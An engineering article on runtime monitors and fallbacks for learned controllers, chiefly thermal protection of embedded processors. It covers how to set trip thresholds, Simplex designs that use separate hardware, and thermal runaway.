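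In the pendulum test, a strong push unsettled the pole and the neural network drove it towards instability. The monitor switched to the conventional controller, which brought the pole back close to upright, and then the network resumed control.

The second machine was a rover that drove along a corridor about 20 metres long. Both sides ran Linux, but the safe side used a stripped-down version without internet access. A laser scanner measured distances ten times a second. As the rover approached an obstacle, the safe side limited its speed to 1.5 metres per second, then to 1, and then stopped it.

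Nesti and colleagues first drove the rover straight at a wall at close to its top speed of 3 metres per second, and confirmed that the limits slowed it in time. They then threw a cardboard box in front of it, and the safe side commanded a stop within one 100-millisecond cycle. In a simulated attack, they doubled the speeds the neural network could command. The rover swerved more and came closer to the walls, so the safe side repeatedly slowed it down. The rover still reached the end of the corridor without an emergency stop.

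These tests are better evidence for the speed limits than for the isolation between the two sides. The simulated attacker used a speed multiplier that the researchers had built in for the attack, and they concede this might not count as a proper cyberattack. None of the reported tests crashed the Linux kernel or attacked the hypervisor. Three of the seven authors have financial ties to Accelerat, the company that makes CLARE.

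The learned controller and the monitor still share a chip and depend on the same hypervisor. This matters more for temperature than for a pendulum, because an overheating chip can disable the monitor too.

### A separate chip

Early Simplex designs ran all three parts as software on the same machine. Bak, Chivukula and colleagues (2009), in *The system-level simplex architecture for improved real-time embedded system safety*, pointed out that this leaves even formally verified protection exposed to errors in the operating system and the microprocessor. Their design moves the decision module and the safe controller to dedicated hardware, an FPGA. When they deliberately caused faults in the control software and operating system of an inverted pendulum, the system withstood them. They also applied the design to a heart pacemaker.

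Dedicated hardware can also be easier to verify, because it has no operating system and its logic is small. Bak (2009) used model checking to help design the decision logic for the case study in *Industrial Application of the System-Level Simplex Architecture for Real-Time Embedded System Safety*, then generated the circuit-description code from the verified design. Model checking automatically searches a design's possible states for violations of its requirements.

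*S3A* (Mohan, Bak and colleagues, 2012) extended the architecture to deal with attackers, in response to Stuxnet, a computer worm that had reprogrammed industrial controllers. In one instance, Stuxnet ran a motor at 1,410 hertz and then at 2 hertz, outside its normal range of 807 to 1,210 hertz, while the operators' screens showed that everything was normal.

Their test system was another inverted pendulum. An ordinary computer ran the main controller 50 times a second, but all sensor readings and motor commands passed through an FPGA, which also held the safe controller. The FPGA monitored the pendulum and the main controller's timing. The main controller sent a message at the start and end of each calculation, and the FPGA took over if the calculation lasted less than 4.6 or more than 5.7 microseconds. This is in effect a windowed watchdog timer with a very narrow window.

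To imitate malicious code, Mohan and colleagues added short loops of arithmetic to the controller. Even the smallest loop made the calculation take too long, and the FPGA could detect this within 5.7 microseconds. For comparison, they ordered the motor to knock the pendulum over while the FPGA monitored only the pendulum's state. Detection then took five control cycles, or 100 milliseconds. (A table in the paper gives 10 milliseconds, but five cycles at 50 per second take 100.)

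The timing check would probably work less well for a learned controller. Mohan and colleagues got such consistent timing by running a simple controller with interrupts disabled and a neighbouring core switched off. In the pendulum system of Nesti and colleagues, the time for the neural network's answer to arrive varied by more than 3.6 milliseconds, and malicious code could easily run undetected within that variation. The check on the machine's physical state avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on how the controller calculates its commands.

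Temperature monitoring also doesn't need microsecond detection, because the example board takes seconds to heat from its trip threshold to its limit. The benefit of using a separate chip to monitor temperature is that it keeps working through a kernel fault or an attack on the main processor.

A separate chip guards only against the dangers its designers chose to monitor. Mohan and colleagues note that their design would not have stopped Stuxnet from damaging the motors unless the decision module had been checking for harmful motor speeds. The chip also has to sit between the controller and the machine, which makes it hard to add to some existing systems.

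### The chip's own thermal protection

ZeroDVFS has an independent layer of protection built into the processor, but its first few stages are software.

The Linux kernel assigns *trip points*, temperatures at which it acts, to each part of a device whose temperature it manages. At the lower ones, it cools the part, for example by running a fan or limiting the processor's speed. At the critical trip point, according to the kernel documentation, it first attempts an orderly shutdown. If the machine is still running after a preset time, the kernel tries to turn off the power directly, and if that fails too, it forces a restart.

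Developers added the later steps because an orderly shutdown can fail. According to a Linux kernel change note, the power-off command can report success but leave a dangerously hot machine running if the system is still loading its drivers. The kernel has since gained an option to reboot at a critical temperature instead of shutting down.

All of these steps depend on a working kernel, and software can turn them off. The Linux kernel documentation describes a "disabled" mode in which the kernel doesn't act at trip points, so that other programs can manage the temperature. An engineer might choose this mode to stop the kernel from interfering with a learned controller. Similarly, Pivezhandi and colleagues disabled an Intel processor's power-state management in their tests to give the learned controller complete control.

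The next stages are circuits that work without the kernel. With hardware throttling, the chip slows its own clock when a sensor detects that it is too hot. This seems to happen in practice, since Pivezhandi and colleagues list thermal throttling among the reasons for discarding runs from their TX2 data.

If the chip gets hotter still, a sensor can shut it down. NVIDIA's *Thermal Management* describes a sensor that does this at a set temperature, 91 °C in its example, with two backups, an always-on sensor on the chip and another sensor outside it. According to NVIDIA, the always-on sensor in the Tegra family, which includes the TX2, triggers the shutdown by signalling a separate power-management chip. This arrangement can still shut the chip down if the main sensor or the software fails.

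The hardware compares the temperature with a limit, but firmware sets that limit when the system starts, so anyone who can change the firmware can change the limit. NVIDIA's *Configuring Thermal Shutdown* gives example limits of 125 °C for its Orin chip and 115 °C for its Thor chip.

The automatic shutdown may be off by default. NVIDIA's *Thermal Shutdown* explains that on its platform for cars, an overheating chip normally only notifies a separate safety manager. The safety versions of that platform also lack hardware throttling, according to NVIDIA's *Thermal Management* for DriveOS 7.2.5. This is probably because a computer that suddenly slows down or switches off in a moving car could be more dangerous than a hot one. Engineers who rely on the chip's own protection therefore need to check that it is on.

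They also need to check what it protects. Manufacturers set the shutdown temperature to save the chip, while the rest of the device may have a much lower limit. Suppose the example board had no monitor except a shutdown at 91 °C. At full power, it would reach this temperature about 35 seconds after a cold start, 18 seconds after passing its 70 °C limit. At a steady 15 W, it would settle at 85 °C, so the shutdown would never happen and the board would stay 15 degrees above its limit indefinitely. Similarly, if ZeroDVFS's daemon failed, the chip's own protection might save the chip, but it wouldn't enforce the daemon's 60 °C threshold.

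A thermal fuse is simpler still. It contains a material that melts at a certain temperature and permanently breaks the circuit, and no software can prevent this. But it responds to its own temperature, so it reacts late if it is far from the hottest part, and someone has to replace it once it has melted. Fuses are therefore better for preventing fires than for enforcing an everyday operating limit.

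### What software does better

A software monitor is cheap because it runs on existing hardware. The alternatives can require processor cores and design time as well as money. On the rover, the safe side took up two of the four processor cores, and Nesti and colleagues needed several rounds of design to divide the devices between the two sides. Of the watchdog arrangements In Compliance describes, a companion processor or FPGA is the most flexible but the most expensive. It loses much of its benefit if it shares a power supply with the main processor.

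Software can also check more complicated conditions than a simple comparator, which compares one measurement with one number. The pendulum's monitor combines four measurements, and the rover's reduces up to 300,000 laser points to three distances in every cycle. Unlike a thermal fuse, a temperature daemon could trip earlier when the chip is heating up quickly, respond in stages, keep a log for engineers to study and receive new thresholds in an update.

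Hardware is not automatically correct either. Mohan and colleagues acknowledge that their system is secure only if the FPGA's logic is right. They argue that the FPGA can be trusted because it only has to keep the machine safe, so engineers can improve the main controller without changing the FPGA.

Designers can combine the two. On the example board, a daemon could trip at 65 °C and handle almost every case, and a small microcontroller with its own temperature sensor could force the chip to minimum power at 67 °C. With the same 0.3-second delay and 2 °C sensor error, the board would peak below 70 °C even if the daemon had crashed. For background work on a well-cooled board, the daemon and the chip's built-in protection may be enough. The microcontroller is more useful when the limit protects something other than the chip, such as a battery, because the chip's shutdown could come too late.

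## Where should the trip threshold be set?

The trip threshold should be far enough below the limit that the machine can't reach the limit before the fallback starts to cool it. When a monitor's reading reaches the threshold, the true temperature may already be higher than the reading. It then keeps rising until the power drops, and some parts may go on warming after that. The threshold has to leave room for all of this:

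T_trip ≤ T_limit − e − r·τ − o

- e is the most by which the sensor can read below the hottest point that the limit applies to.
- r is the fastest rate at which the machine can heat up near the threshold.
- τ is the longest possible time between crossing the threshold and the drop in power.
- o is the largest rise that can still happen after the power drops.

The rule follows from adding up the worst cases. When the reading reaches T_trip, the true temperature is at most T_trip + e. It then rises by at most r·τ before the power drops and by at most o afterwards, so the peak is at most T_trip + e + r·τ + o. The rule keeps this peak at or below the limit.

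The r·τ term is the safety margin from the Simplex proof, except that τ also includes the time the power takes to drop.

On the example board, the sensor reads up to 2 °C low, and the board heats at 2 °C per second at 65 °C and full power. It warms by 0.4 °C in the 0.2 seconds that the power takes to drop, and by another 0.2 °C in the 0.1 seconds between readings. Nothing keeps warming after the power drops. The highest safe threshold is therefore 70 − 2 − 0.6 = 67.4 °C, and the board's actual threshold of 65 °C leaves a margin of 2.4 °C.

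### Sensor error and hot spots

Part of the sensor error is ordinary inaccuracy, which engineers can measure by holding the chip at a known temperature. According to NVIDIA's *Power Management for TX2/TX2i Devices*, the TX2's on-chip sensors have a precision margin of 0.5 °C. The board also has a separate sensor chip that reads a diode on the processor, and NVIDIA validates that sensor's correction in oil-bath experiments.

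The other part comes from the sensor's position. A sensor measures the temperature at its own spot on the chip, and the hottest spot may be a few millimetres away. The temperature difference between the two can grow very quickly, because a small patch of silicon takes little heat to warm. A patch 2 millimetres square and half a millimetre thick needs about 0.0033 joules to warm by 1 °C. If a busy core puts an extra 2 watts into it, the patch starts to heat at about 600 °C per second, some 300 times faster than the example board. The rise slows within milliseconds as the heat spreads, and the patch settles some degrees above its surroundings.

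The gap between the sensor reading and the chip's hottest spot opens too fast for a program that reads the temperature every 100 milliseconds to react. Because the gap opens so fast and then levels off, engineers can treat it as a fixed addition to e and use the slower heating rate of the whole board for r. They can find the gap by running the heaviest load on a single core and comparing the sensor reading with an infrared camera or a detailed thermal simulation.

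Suppose the example board's 70 °C limit applied to its hottest spot, and that spot ran 6 °C above the sensor at full power. The highest safe threshold would fall to 61.4 °C. With the threshold at 65 °C, the spot could reach 73.6 °C even if every part of the monitor worked correctly.

Chip makers reduce the gap between the sensor reading and the chip's hottest point by using several sensors. The TX2 has four in its main processor cluster and reports the highest reading. NVIDIA's car platform has a "virtual" sensor that corrects the readings from different parts of the chip and returns the highest. But a hot spot between two sensors is still hotter than both of them.

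The gap can also change while the chip is running. The TX2's sensors need a minimum voltage to be accurate. On boards that can't guarantee that voltage, the firmware can switch to a single sensor elsewhere on the chip and add a fixed offset to make up for the distance. The offset can be exactly right for only one pattern of heat, so a monitor that relies on it needs a larger e.

### The worst delay, not the usual one

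To measure r, engineers can run whichever of their programs draws the most power and record how fast the temperature rises near the threshold. They need to do this in the hottest air the machine will operate in, because the board loses heat more slowly in hotter air. In 35 °C air, the example board would pass 65 °C at 2.5 °C per second, compared with 2 °C per second in 25 °C air.

The delay τ is harder to measure because the rare cases matter most. On the example board, the temperature rises about half a degree during the usual delay, but a stall of 2.7 seconds at full power heats the board from 65 to 70 °C. If the sensor is also reading 2 °C low, a stall of 1.6 seconds is enough to reach 70 °C. An average over thousands of normal cycles would not reveal either problem.

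*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) shows how far the worst-case run time can exceed the average. In this Simplex design, the extra run-time work took 0.0281 milliseconds on average but 4.13 milliseconds at worst, almost 150 times as long. The worst case still fitted easily into the 50-millisecond control period, but the paper calls for further investigation of the discrepancy. A longer test might have recorded an even longer time.

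A separate timer can limit the delay, so designers don't have to rely on the longest one they have observed. Suppose the timer forces the example board to minimum power if no temperature reading arrives for 0.5 seconds. The power takes another 0.2 seconds to drop, so the longest delay is 0.7 seconds, however long the monitor stalls. Allowing 1.4 °C for this delay puts the highest safe threshold at 66.6 °C.

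It's also easy to leave out part of the delay. *Compiling Spatial Certificates into Temporal Contracts for Latency-Aware Control* (2026) sets its threshold in time. Each controller has a certificate, a proof that it is safe for a certain period, and the fallback takes over when the time left is no more than one sampling interval. The proof assumes that the switch is instant. If the example board used this rule with a perfect sensor, the trip could come just before 70 °C, and the board would reach about 70.35 °C in the 0.2 seconds the power takes to drop. Engineers would have to set the trip for 0.3 seconds left instead of 0.1.

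### Heat that arrives after the trip

The term o is zero for the example board itself, because the board starts to cool as soon as the power drops, but it is positive for a part whose temperature lags behind the board's. Suppose a nearby battery moves towards the board's temperature with a time constant of 40 seconds, and has reached 55 °C when the board trips at 65 °C. The battery keeps warming for about 8 seconds because the board is still hotter, and it peaks at 55.9 °C. If the battery's limit were 55.5 °C, the trip would come too late to keep the battery within it.

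Engineers can measure how far temperatures rise after a cut-off by heating the device to its threshold, cutting the power and recording the highest temperature each part reaches. They need to repeat the test from different starting conditions, because a battery that starts warm behaves differently from one that starts cold.

The table shows how the highest safe threshold changes on the example board when one condition changes at a time. The heating figures use a constant 2 °C per second.

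| Condition | Sensor error and hot-spot gap | Heating during the delay | Highest safe threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal 0.3-second delay | 2 °C | 0.6 °C | 67.4 °C |
| Timer caps the delay at 0.7 seconds | 2 °C | 1.4 °C | 66.6 °C |
| Delay can reach 2 seconds | 2 °C | 4 °C | 64 °C |
| Limit applies to a spot 6 °C hotter | 8 °C | 0.6 °C | 61.4 °C |

### ZeroDVFS's thresholds

The rule is useless if T_limit is wrong, and ZeroDVFS seems to have this problem. Pivezhandi and colleagues based their daemon's 60 °C trip on a throttling point of 70 °C for the TX2, but gave that point as 50 °C elsewhere. If 50 °C were correct, the daemon would trip 10 °C above the point where throttling begins.

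NVIDIA's documentation supports neither figure. In its default settings, software throttling of the processor starts at 95.5 °C and hardware throttling at 97.5 °C. The 50 °C figure may come from the fan, which NVIDIA lists at 51.0 °C in the same column as the throttling temperatures. The guide does mention 70 °C, but as one of four trip points in a made-up example, along with 55, 60 and 65 °C. (The 95.5 °C trip point is adjustable, so the researchers' own board could have throttled earlier, but they present both figures as properties of the TX2.)

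The daemon therefore trips about 35 degrees below the default throttling point, not ten. If the daemon stalled, a chip heating at the example board's 2 °C per second would take almost 18 seconds to cross that margin, so the daemon protects the chip better than the paper's numbers suggest. But the learned controller also loses a wide range of temperatures in which NVIDIA's default settings would not slow the processor. NVIDIA runs the fan first to put off throttling until the chip is much hotter, whereas the daemon steps in nine degrees above the fan's trip point.

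A 60 °C threshold could still be sensible for a device with a battery or a case that people touch, but the engineers would have to derive it from the battery's or the case's temperature limit. A threshold derived from throttling has to change with the board. Pivezhandi and colleagues give the Orin NX's throttling point as 85 °C, so the same ten-degree rule would put its trip threshold at 75 °C.

### Several thresholds instead of one

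A single threshold forces designers to choose between a mild response that may not be enough and a drastic one that is often unnecessary. Many systems use several thresholds with progressively stronger responses. These are NVIDIA's defaults for the TX2's main processor cores:

| Temperature | Response |
|---|---|
| 51.0 °C | The fan comes into use |
| 95.5 °C | Software lowers the maximum clock speeds step by step |
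| 97.5 °C | Hardware throttles the clock by 87.5% |
| 101.0 °C | The operating system starts an orderly shutdown |
| 101.5 °C | Hardware shuts the system down |

The hardware throttling is meant for fast events, such as temperature spikes, that software would be too slow to catch. The hardware does not notify the operating system when it throttles.

The threshold rule also applies between stages, with the next stage's threshold in place of the limit. The gap between the two must be wide enough for the milder response to work before the stronger one starts. Half a degree leaves little time for an orderly shutdown. A chip heating at only 0.1 °C per second would cross it in five seconds, possibly before the operating system had saved its files. NVIDIA's guide also gives a second set of hardware shutdown temperatures, 100.0 to 100.5 °C, without making clear which version of the module each set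 applies to. On a board that combined the lower set with the 101.0 °C software threshold, the hardware would shut down before the orderly shutdown could start.

Two monitors can also disagree about the temperature. Suppose the example board has both the daemon that trips at 65 °C and the microcontroller that trips at 67 °C, and each one's sensor can be wrong by 2 °C in either direction. If the daemon's sensor reads 2 °C low and the microcontroller's reads 2 °C high, the microcontroller trips first, even though the daemon is working. The thresholds would have to be 4.6 °C apart to prevent this, with 4 °C to cover the sensor errors and 0.6 °C to cover the delay. Tripping in the wrong order hardly matters when both monitors only reduce the power, but it matters much more if the microcontroller switches the machine off.

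ZeroDVFS has two stages, at 60 and 65 °C, and both request the lowest frequency. If the first request took effect and the chip kept heating, the second is unlikely to cool it. The second stage helps mainly if the first request failed or another program overrode it.

### What a false trip costs

Lower thresholds are safer, but they cause more false trips, in which the monitor takes control even though the temperature would have stayed within the limit. Suppose a good learned controller is holding the example board at 60 °C, and one bad reading triggers the cut-off. The board then spends 11.4 seconds at minimum power while it cools to 50 °C. If all the power is switching power, the chip runs at 53% of its top speed during this time instead of 76%. One false trip a minute would reduce the chip's work by about 6%.

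Lowering the threshold can reduce performance only slightly if the controller learns to stay below it. Holding the board at 60 °C instead of 65 °C reduces its steady power from 10 to 8.75 W but its speed only from 79% to 76% of the maximum, because power grows with the cube of speed. Much more performance is lost when the controller keeps running into the threshold.

If bad readings are the cause, the monitor can wait for several high readings in a row before tripping. On the example board, requiring three instead of one adds 0.2 seconds to the delay and reduces the margin by 0.4 °C, which still leaves more than enough. This works for isolated errors but not for a sensor that is consistently wrong.

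In other machines the fallback can be dangerous, as a sudden shutdown would be in a moving car. False alarms also lead people to ignore real ones. Leveson and Turner describe how operators of the Therac-25 radiation machine were used to frequent error messages and could often resume treatment by pressing one key. In Tyler, Texas, an operator did this after the machine had delivered an overdose.

Test pilots need to abort a manoeuvre before it becomes unsafe, but not so early that the test is useless. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (Feldman, Harp and colleagues, 2025) uses simulated flights with uncertain aircraft parameters to build a calibrated statistical model of short-term risk. Pilots can then decide when to abort based on how likely a safety violation is, whereas the threshold rule assumes that everything goes as badly as possible at once.

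### Giving the controller time to recover

Some learned controllers can correct their own mistakes, given a little time. Shojaei (2026), in *Reliability-Asymmetric Spacecraft Autonomy*, tested one that steers a simulated spacecraft and works out in flight what is wrong with its actuators, the devices that turn the craft. It recovered from 97.8% of faults that reversed an actuator's effect and 94.4% of faults that changed its strength, provided the faults were within its training range. A conventional controller that made no allowance for faults recovered from none.

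A spacecraft can drift off course while its controller is still adapting. Shojaei found that a guard with a latched trip, which stays in force until something resets it, could suppress even a capable controller. Shojaei's solution is a *recovery-deadline certificate*, under which the guard gives the controller a limited time to recover and takes over if it doesn't.

Shojaei sets the deadline with split conformal prediction, a method that turns past errors or delays into a statistical bound. In its basic form, it works like this:

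1. Engineers run the controller through n faults that it hasn't trained on and record how long each recovery takes.
2. They choose a target, such as 95%, and sort the times from shortest to longest.
3. They use the time at position 0.95 × (n + 1), rounded up, as the deadline. With 99 runs, this is the 95th shortest.

If a new fault comes from the same distribution as the test faults, the controller has at least a 95% chance of recovering before the deadline. The method needs no model of how the controller works.

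A run in which the controller never recovers counts as infinitely long. If the controller recovers from only 94.4% of faults, a 95% deadline will usually be infinite, in which case it never triggers the fallback. Engineers can choose a lower target, or calibrate the deadline only on runs that ended in recovery. With the second option, the 95% applies only to faults from which the controller can recover.

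In Shojaei's tests, the certificate kept the controller 94.5% autonomous, and the guard still caught cases of non-recovery. The 94.5% measures how little the guard interfered, not how often the spacecraft was safe, and it doesn't bound how far the spacecraft could drift before the deadline.

A separate hard limit has to provide that bound. Shojaei's guard also enforces nine formal safety rules, and the Kind 2 model checker verified that the predictor behind them is sound. That proof holds for any distribution of faults, provided the model of the spacecraft is correct.

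The example board could combine the two in the same way. Suppose calibration gives a deadline of 8 seconds. The monitor starts a clock when the board passes 60 °C and trips if the board is still above 60 °C when the deadline expires. It also trips immediately at a hard threshold of 65 °C. If the controller were stuck at full power, the board would reach 65 °C in 2.4 seconds, and the hard threshold would stop it well before the deadline. If the controller let the board settle at 63 °C, only the deadline would catch it. A wrong deadline might make the monitor trip too often or leave the board between 60 and 65 °C for too long, but the board's peak would still be at most 67.6 °C.

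A deadline calibrated on familiar faults is not guaranteed to hold under unfamiliar conditions, and could well be wrong there. When Shojaei tested faults outside the original training range, a retrained controller recovered from only 57 to 67% of them, and four times as much data from inside the range made it worse. Adaptive versions of conformal prediction adjust the margin as errors come in, and *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments* (2026) applies one to run-time protection. These methods control how often the bound fails over the long run, which is not enough if a single failure destroys the machine.

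Engineers can also derive a deadline from a model of the machine. *Reach-Stabilize Control of Control-Affine Systems with Unknown Affine Parameters* (2026) did this for a controller that adapts to unknown parameters. In a simulation that began outside the safe region, the controller returned to it after 0.528 seconds. The proven bound was 2.324 seconds, which holds for every case that satisfies the model's assumptions, but a monitor that used it would wait more than four times as long as this recovery needed. A simpler controller in the same simulation returned to the safe region after 0.707 seconds and then left it again, so a monitor should check that the machine stays there before treating it as recovered.

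The fallback can have a deadline too. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) describes a method that prepares a fallback plan to reach a known recovery region within a fixed number of steps, for any disturbance within set bounds. Requiring a faster recovery leaves fewer states from which the fallback can succeed. *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026) reports that backup controllers for a pendulum were unusable with a one-second deadline because their safe regions were too small, so it used deadlines of 2 and 2.5 seconds instead. On the example board, cooling from 65 to 50 °C takes 15.3 seconds. To return to 50 °C within 10 seconds, the board could be no hotter than 58.4 °C when the power drops, and the trip threshold would have to be lower still.

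## What should take over after a trip?

After a trip, the fallback has to bring the measured quantity down, whatever state the machine is in. For an overheating processor, that usually means running at the lowest speed, and switching off if that isn't enough. A cooling plant has to increase its cooling, and an aircraft has to keep flying.

A fallback needs enough authority, meaning its strongest action can overcome the worst conditions the machine will meet. It must not depend on the part that just failed. It also has to provide acceptable service, because it may run for a while.

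### Authority, independence and service

Running at minimum power lets the example board cool enough only in air below 58 °C, because the board stays 12 °C warmer than the air. Switching the board off would work in air up to 70 °C, because it would then produce no heat.

Real devices can have much less thermal headroom. In *EarDVFS*, Kwak, Oh and colleagues (2025) ran a graphics-heavy program on a Google Pixel 6 phone for ten minutes with its processors fixed at their minimum frequencies. The CPU reached 45 °C in 10 °C air and 70 °C in 30 °C air. With a 60 °C threshold like ZeroDVFS's, a monitor would trip on this phone on a warm day, and minimum frequency would not bring the temperature back under the threshold.

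Neighbouring parts also affect the processor's temperature. In 20 °C air, the phone's CPU rose from 42.8 to 60.9 °C when the average temperature of parts such as the battery and display rose from 20 to 40 °C. A fallback for a phone may therefore have to dim the screen or stop charging as well as slow the processor. Engineers can check whether a fallback limits the temperature enough by running the heaviest workload under it, in the hottest air they expect, until the temperature settles.

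A fixed action such as "go to the lowest speed" also doesn't depend on most of the things that can fail, because it needs no temperature reading, model or workload estimate. A fallback that steers towards a target temperature needs a working sensor, so it won't work if a broken sensor caused the trip.

If a fallback can cool the board more than it needs to, it can slow the chip less. Suppose the example board's fallback allowed 5 W instead of 3 W. If all the power is switching power, the chip would run at 63% of its top speed instead of 53%. But cooling from 65 to 50 °C would take 27.7 seconds instead of 15.3, and the fallback would work only in air below 50 °C.

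### Linux governors as fallbacks

Linux's standard governors ignore temperature, so most of them make poor thermal fallbacks. The table shows what each would do on the example board if the chip stayed fully busy after a trip.

| Governor | Speed it requests | Where the board settles |
|---|---|---|
| powersave | Lowest allowed | 37 °C |
| schedutil | Highest allowed | 105 °C |
| ondemand | Highest allowed | 105 °C |
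| conservative | Steps up to the highest allowed | 105 °C |
| performance | Highest allowed | 105 °C |

The load-based governors do better when the chip is lightly loaded. If the chip is half used, schedutil runs it at 62.5% of top speed, which draws at most 4.9 W and lets the board cool to about 45 °C. But the work that heated the chip is usually still there after the trip, so designers can't count on a light load.

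Even the powersave governor needs checking, because it can't go below a minimum frequency that another program has raised. It also needs checking on Intel machines where the intel_pstate driver sets the processor frequency, because "powersave" there adjusts the speed to the load.

ZeroDVFS falls back to the ondemand governor when a prediction is uncertain or missing. This lets work continue, but it can run the chip hotter than the action it replaces. If the model selects 60% of top speed and the uncertainty check rejects it, ondemand may take a busy chip to the highest speed allowed, which is tolerable only because the temperature daemon keeps running.

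In the daemon's own fallback, the 65 °C stage adds little protection beyond the 60 °C stage, because both request the same minimum frequency. This is an inference from the settings, since Pivezhandi and colleagues report benchmark temperatures of 42.1 to 44.0 °C, which are too low to test either stage. Turning off some cores or the graphics processor at 65 °C would be a stronger response.

### Throttling and shutdown

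Linux can combine a load-based governor with a frequency ceiling that depends on temperature. Kwak and colleagues explain that the kernel gives each processor a number called its cooling state, and each increase of one removes the highest remaining frequency level. At the maximum cooling state, only the lowest frequency is left. The governor may still request full speed, but the processor runs no faster than the ceiling.

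With such a ceiling, even ondemand can serve as a thermal fallback, as long as the ceiling comes down quickly enough. The Jetson TX2 has 12 frequency levels, so if a monitor removed one every 0.1 seconds, the last reduction would come one second after the first. On the example board, allowing for another second of heating at 2 °C per second would lower the highest safe trip threshold from 67.4 to 65.4 °C.

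Throttling can also oscillate. After ten minutes of 3D rendering in 20 °C air, the Pixel 6 began to alternate between slowing down as it heated up and speeding up as it cooled, so its frame rate rose and fell. When Kwak and colleagues set lower ceilings from the start of a 30-minute run, the oscillation disappeared, the average frame rate held up and power consumption fell by 10.3%.

Their learned controller sets ceilings like these and lets the phone's normal governor choose the speed below them. This makes fallback convenient because the governor is already running when the learned part fails. Something still has to reset a bad ceiling, unless the design relies on the phone's ordinary throttling to correct it.

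Shutdown is the last stage because it ends all service. *Analysis and Control of Power-Temperature Dynamics in Heterogeneous Multiprocessors* (Bhat, Gumussoy and Ogras, 2020) describes phones and similar devices that first lower frequencies or turn off cores, and in extreme cases shut down. Shutdown has to be available because a chip at its lowest speed still leaks current, and the leakage grows as the chip heats up.

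### When the lowest speed can't stop the heating

Kwak and colleagues ran a program on a phone at a fixed frequency and found that the phone used 22.3% more power with its processors at 60 °C than at 30 °C. They attribute the increase to leakage and higher electrical resistance.

Usually this feedback dies out. A little extra heat causes a little extra leakage, but the cooling also removes more heat from a hotter chip, so the temperature settles. In *thermal runaway*, each extra degree adds more heat from leakage than the cooling can remove, and the temperature keeps climbing.

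Bhat, Gumussoy and Ogras (2017), in *Power-Temperature Stability and Safety Analysis for Multiprocessor Systems*, worked out when this happens. They write the chip's power as

P = P_C + V · κ₁ · T² · exp(κ₂ / T)

P_C is the power that doesn't depend on temperature, mostly switching power. The rest is leakage, which does depend on it. V is the voltage, T is the absolute temperature, and κ₁ (positive) and κ₂ (negative) are constants of the chip. As the temperature rises, leakage increases more and more steeply over the relevant range, while the heat removed by cooling increases linearly. Bhat and colleagues prove that the two curves cross either twice or never, except in the borderline case where they just touch.

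If the curves cross twice, the lower crossing is a stable temperature. A chip that starts below the upper crossing cools or warms towards that stable temperature, and one that starts above it runs away. If the curves never cross, the chip runs away from any starting temperature.

Leakage therefore changes the recoverable set. A leaky version of the example board might draw 2 W of switching power at its lowest speed, plus 1 W of leakage power at 37 °C, with the leakage doubling for every 20 °C rise. With a working heat sink, this board still settles at 37 °C under the fallback and can recover from any temperature below about 129 °C.

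Now suppose the heat sink comes loose and the thermal resistance rises from 4 to 10 °C/W. A board drawing a constant 3 W would settle at 55 °C, well below its limit. The leaky board has no stable temperature, so even at its lowest speed it keeps heating until a part fails or something cuts the power. A governor can't prevent this because it can't reduce the speed any further.

The same analysis gives the most power a fallback may draw. In the example board's terms, to settle at a temperature T* or lower, it must satisfy

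P_C ≤ (T* − Tₐ)/R − leakage at T*

Without leakage, the board with a working heat sink could draw 11.25 W and settle at 70 °C. On the leaky version, leakage at 70 °C uses 3.1 W of that, leaving 8.1 W for everything else.

Bhat and colleagues tested their predictions on an Odroid XU3, a small board with a phone processor. Across 14 workloads, the predicted settling temperature was off by 2.3 °C on average and 5.8 °C at worst. Their software ran for only about 75 microseconds in every 100 milliseconds, so a monitor could use it to predict when throttling won't be enough and go straight to shutdown. The prediction shouldn't replace the fixed threshold, because an error of 5.8 °C is larger than the example board's margin, and the method relies on the cooling being as good as it was during calibration.

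In one of the tests, throttling was barely strong enough. The chip was heading for a predicted 102 °C when throttling began at 85 °C, and it then approached 86 °C instead. Because throttling didn't bring the temperature back below 85 °C, a learned controller with a re-enable threshold lower than that would never have regained control.

None of the measured workloads caused thermal runaway. The hottest settled at 109 °C, with the board's normal temperature limit overridden. Bhat and colleagues stopped another run at 93 °C to protect the board, as the temperature was predicted to settle at almost 150 °C. On this board, the practical danger was a stable temperature that was far too high. Runaway would require a chip that leaks more current, higher power consumption or worse cooling.

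In 2020, Bhat and colleagues improved service during throttling by slowing only the program that caused the overheating. They warned that the method doesn't transfer directly to high-performance servers, whose power can change within milliseconds.

### Machines that can't just switch off

Stopping a processor protects it by cooling it, but some machines are safe only while something controls them. A two-wheeled balancing robot falls over if its motors are cut, so its fallback has to be a simpler balancing controller, like the conventional one that took over the pendulum in the tests by Nesti and colleagues. That controller needs working angle sensors and motors. If those fail, the best remaining option may be a controlled fall or a stand that drops down.

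Vehicles need a fallback that takes them to a safe place. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) suggest that a car could steer to the side of the road and stop, and that a drone could fly to the nearest emergency landing site. For a group of fixed-wing aircraft, which can't stop in the air, they suggest flying in non-intersecting circles until a human can intervene. Circling is safe only while the fuel lasts.

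Switching off a cooling system causes overheating rather than preventing it, so the fallback should usually be maximum cooling.

Ghazal, Hameed and colleagues (2026), in *Machine-Learning-Assisted Hybrid Cooling of a Raspberry Pi 5*, built a small system of this kind. Its heat sink has a fan on top and contains paraffin wax, which absorbs heat as it melts at 53 to 57 °C. A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, predicts the processor's temperature 30 seconds ahead. The controller sets the fan speed using this prediction and fixed temperature bands. If the measured temperature passes a critical threshold or a sensor reading is invalid, the controller ignores the prediction, runs the fan at maximum and logs the event.

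This is a sensible fallback because a false trip only adds some noise and wastes some electricity. The designers can therefore trip on any suspicious reading. False trips would do much more harm if the fallback drastically slowed the processor.

The fan also seems to have ample cooling capacity. At about 99% load, the processor peaked at 59.5 °C with the full system. With no added cooling, it began to throttle after about 75 seconds and levelled off at about 85 °C. With only the wax and copper foam, it peaked about 9 °C higher than with the full system, so they would still give some protection if the fan stopped, until the wax melted.

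Ghazal and colleagues write that the safety limits keep the processor below 85 °C even if the model misbehaves or a sensor fails, but the safety check is only weakly independent of the model. The sensing, prediction, safety check and fan control all run on the Raspberry Pi that the fan is cooling, so a crash could stop the check along with the model. A validity check should catch a missing reading but could pass a sensor stuck at a plausible 50 °C. The reported results cover normal operation and don't include a test of the override.

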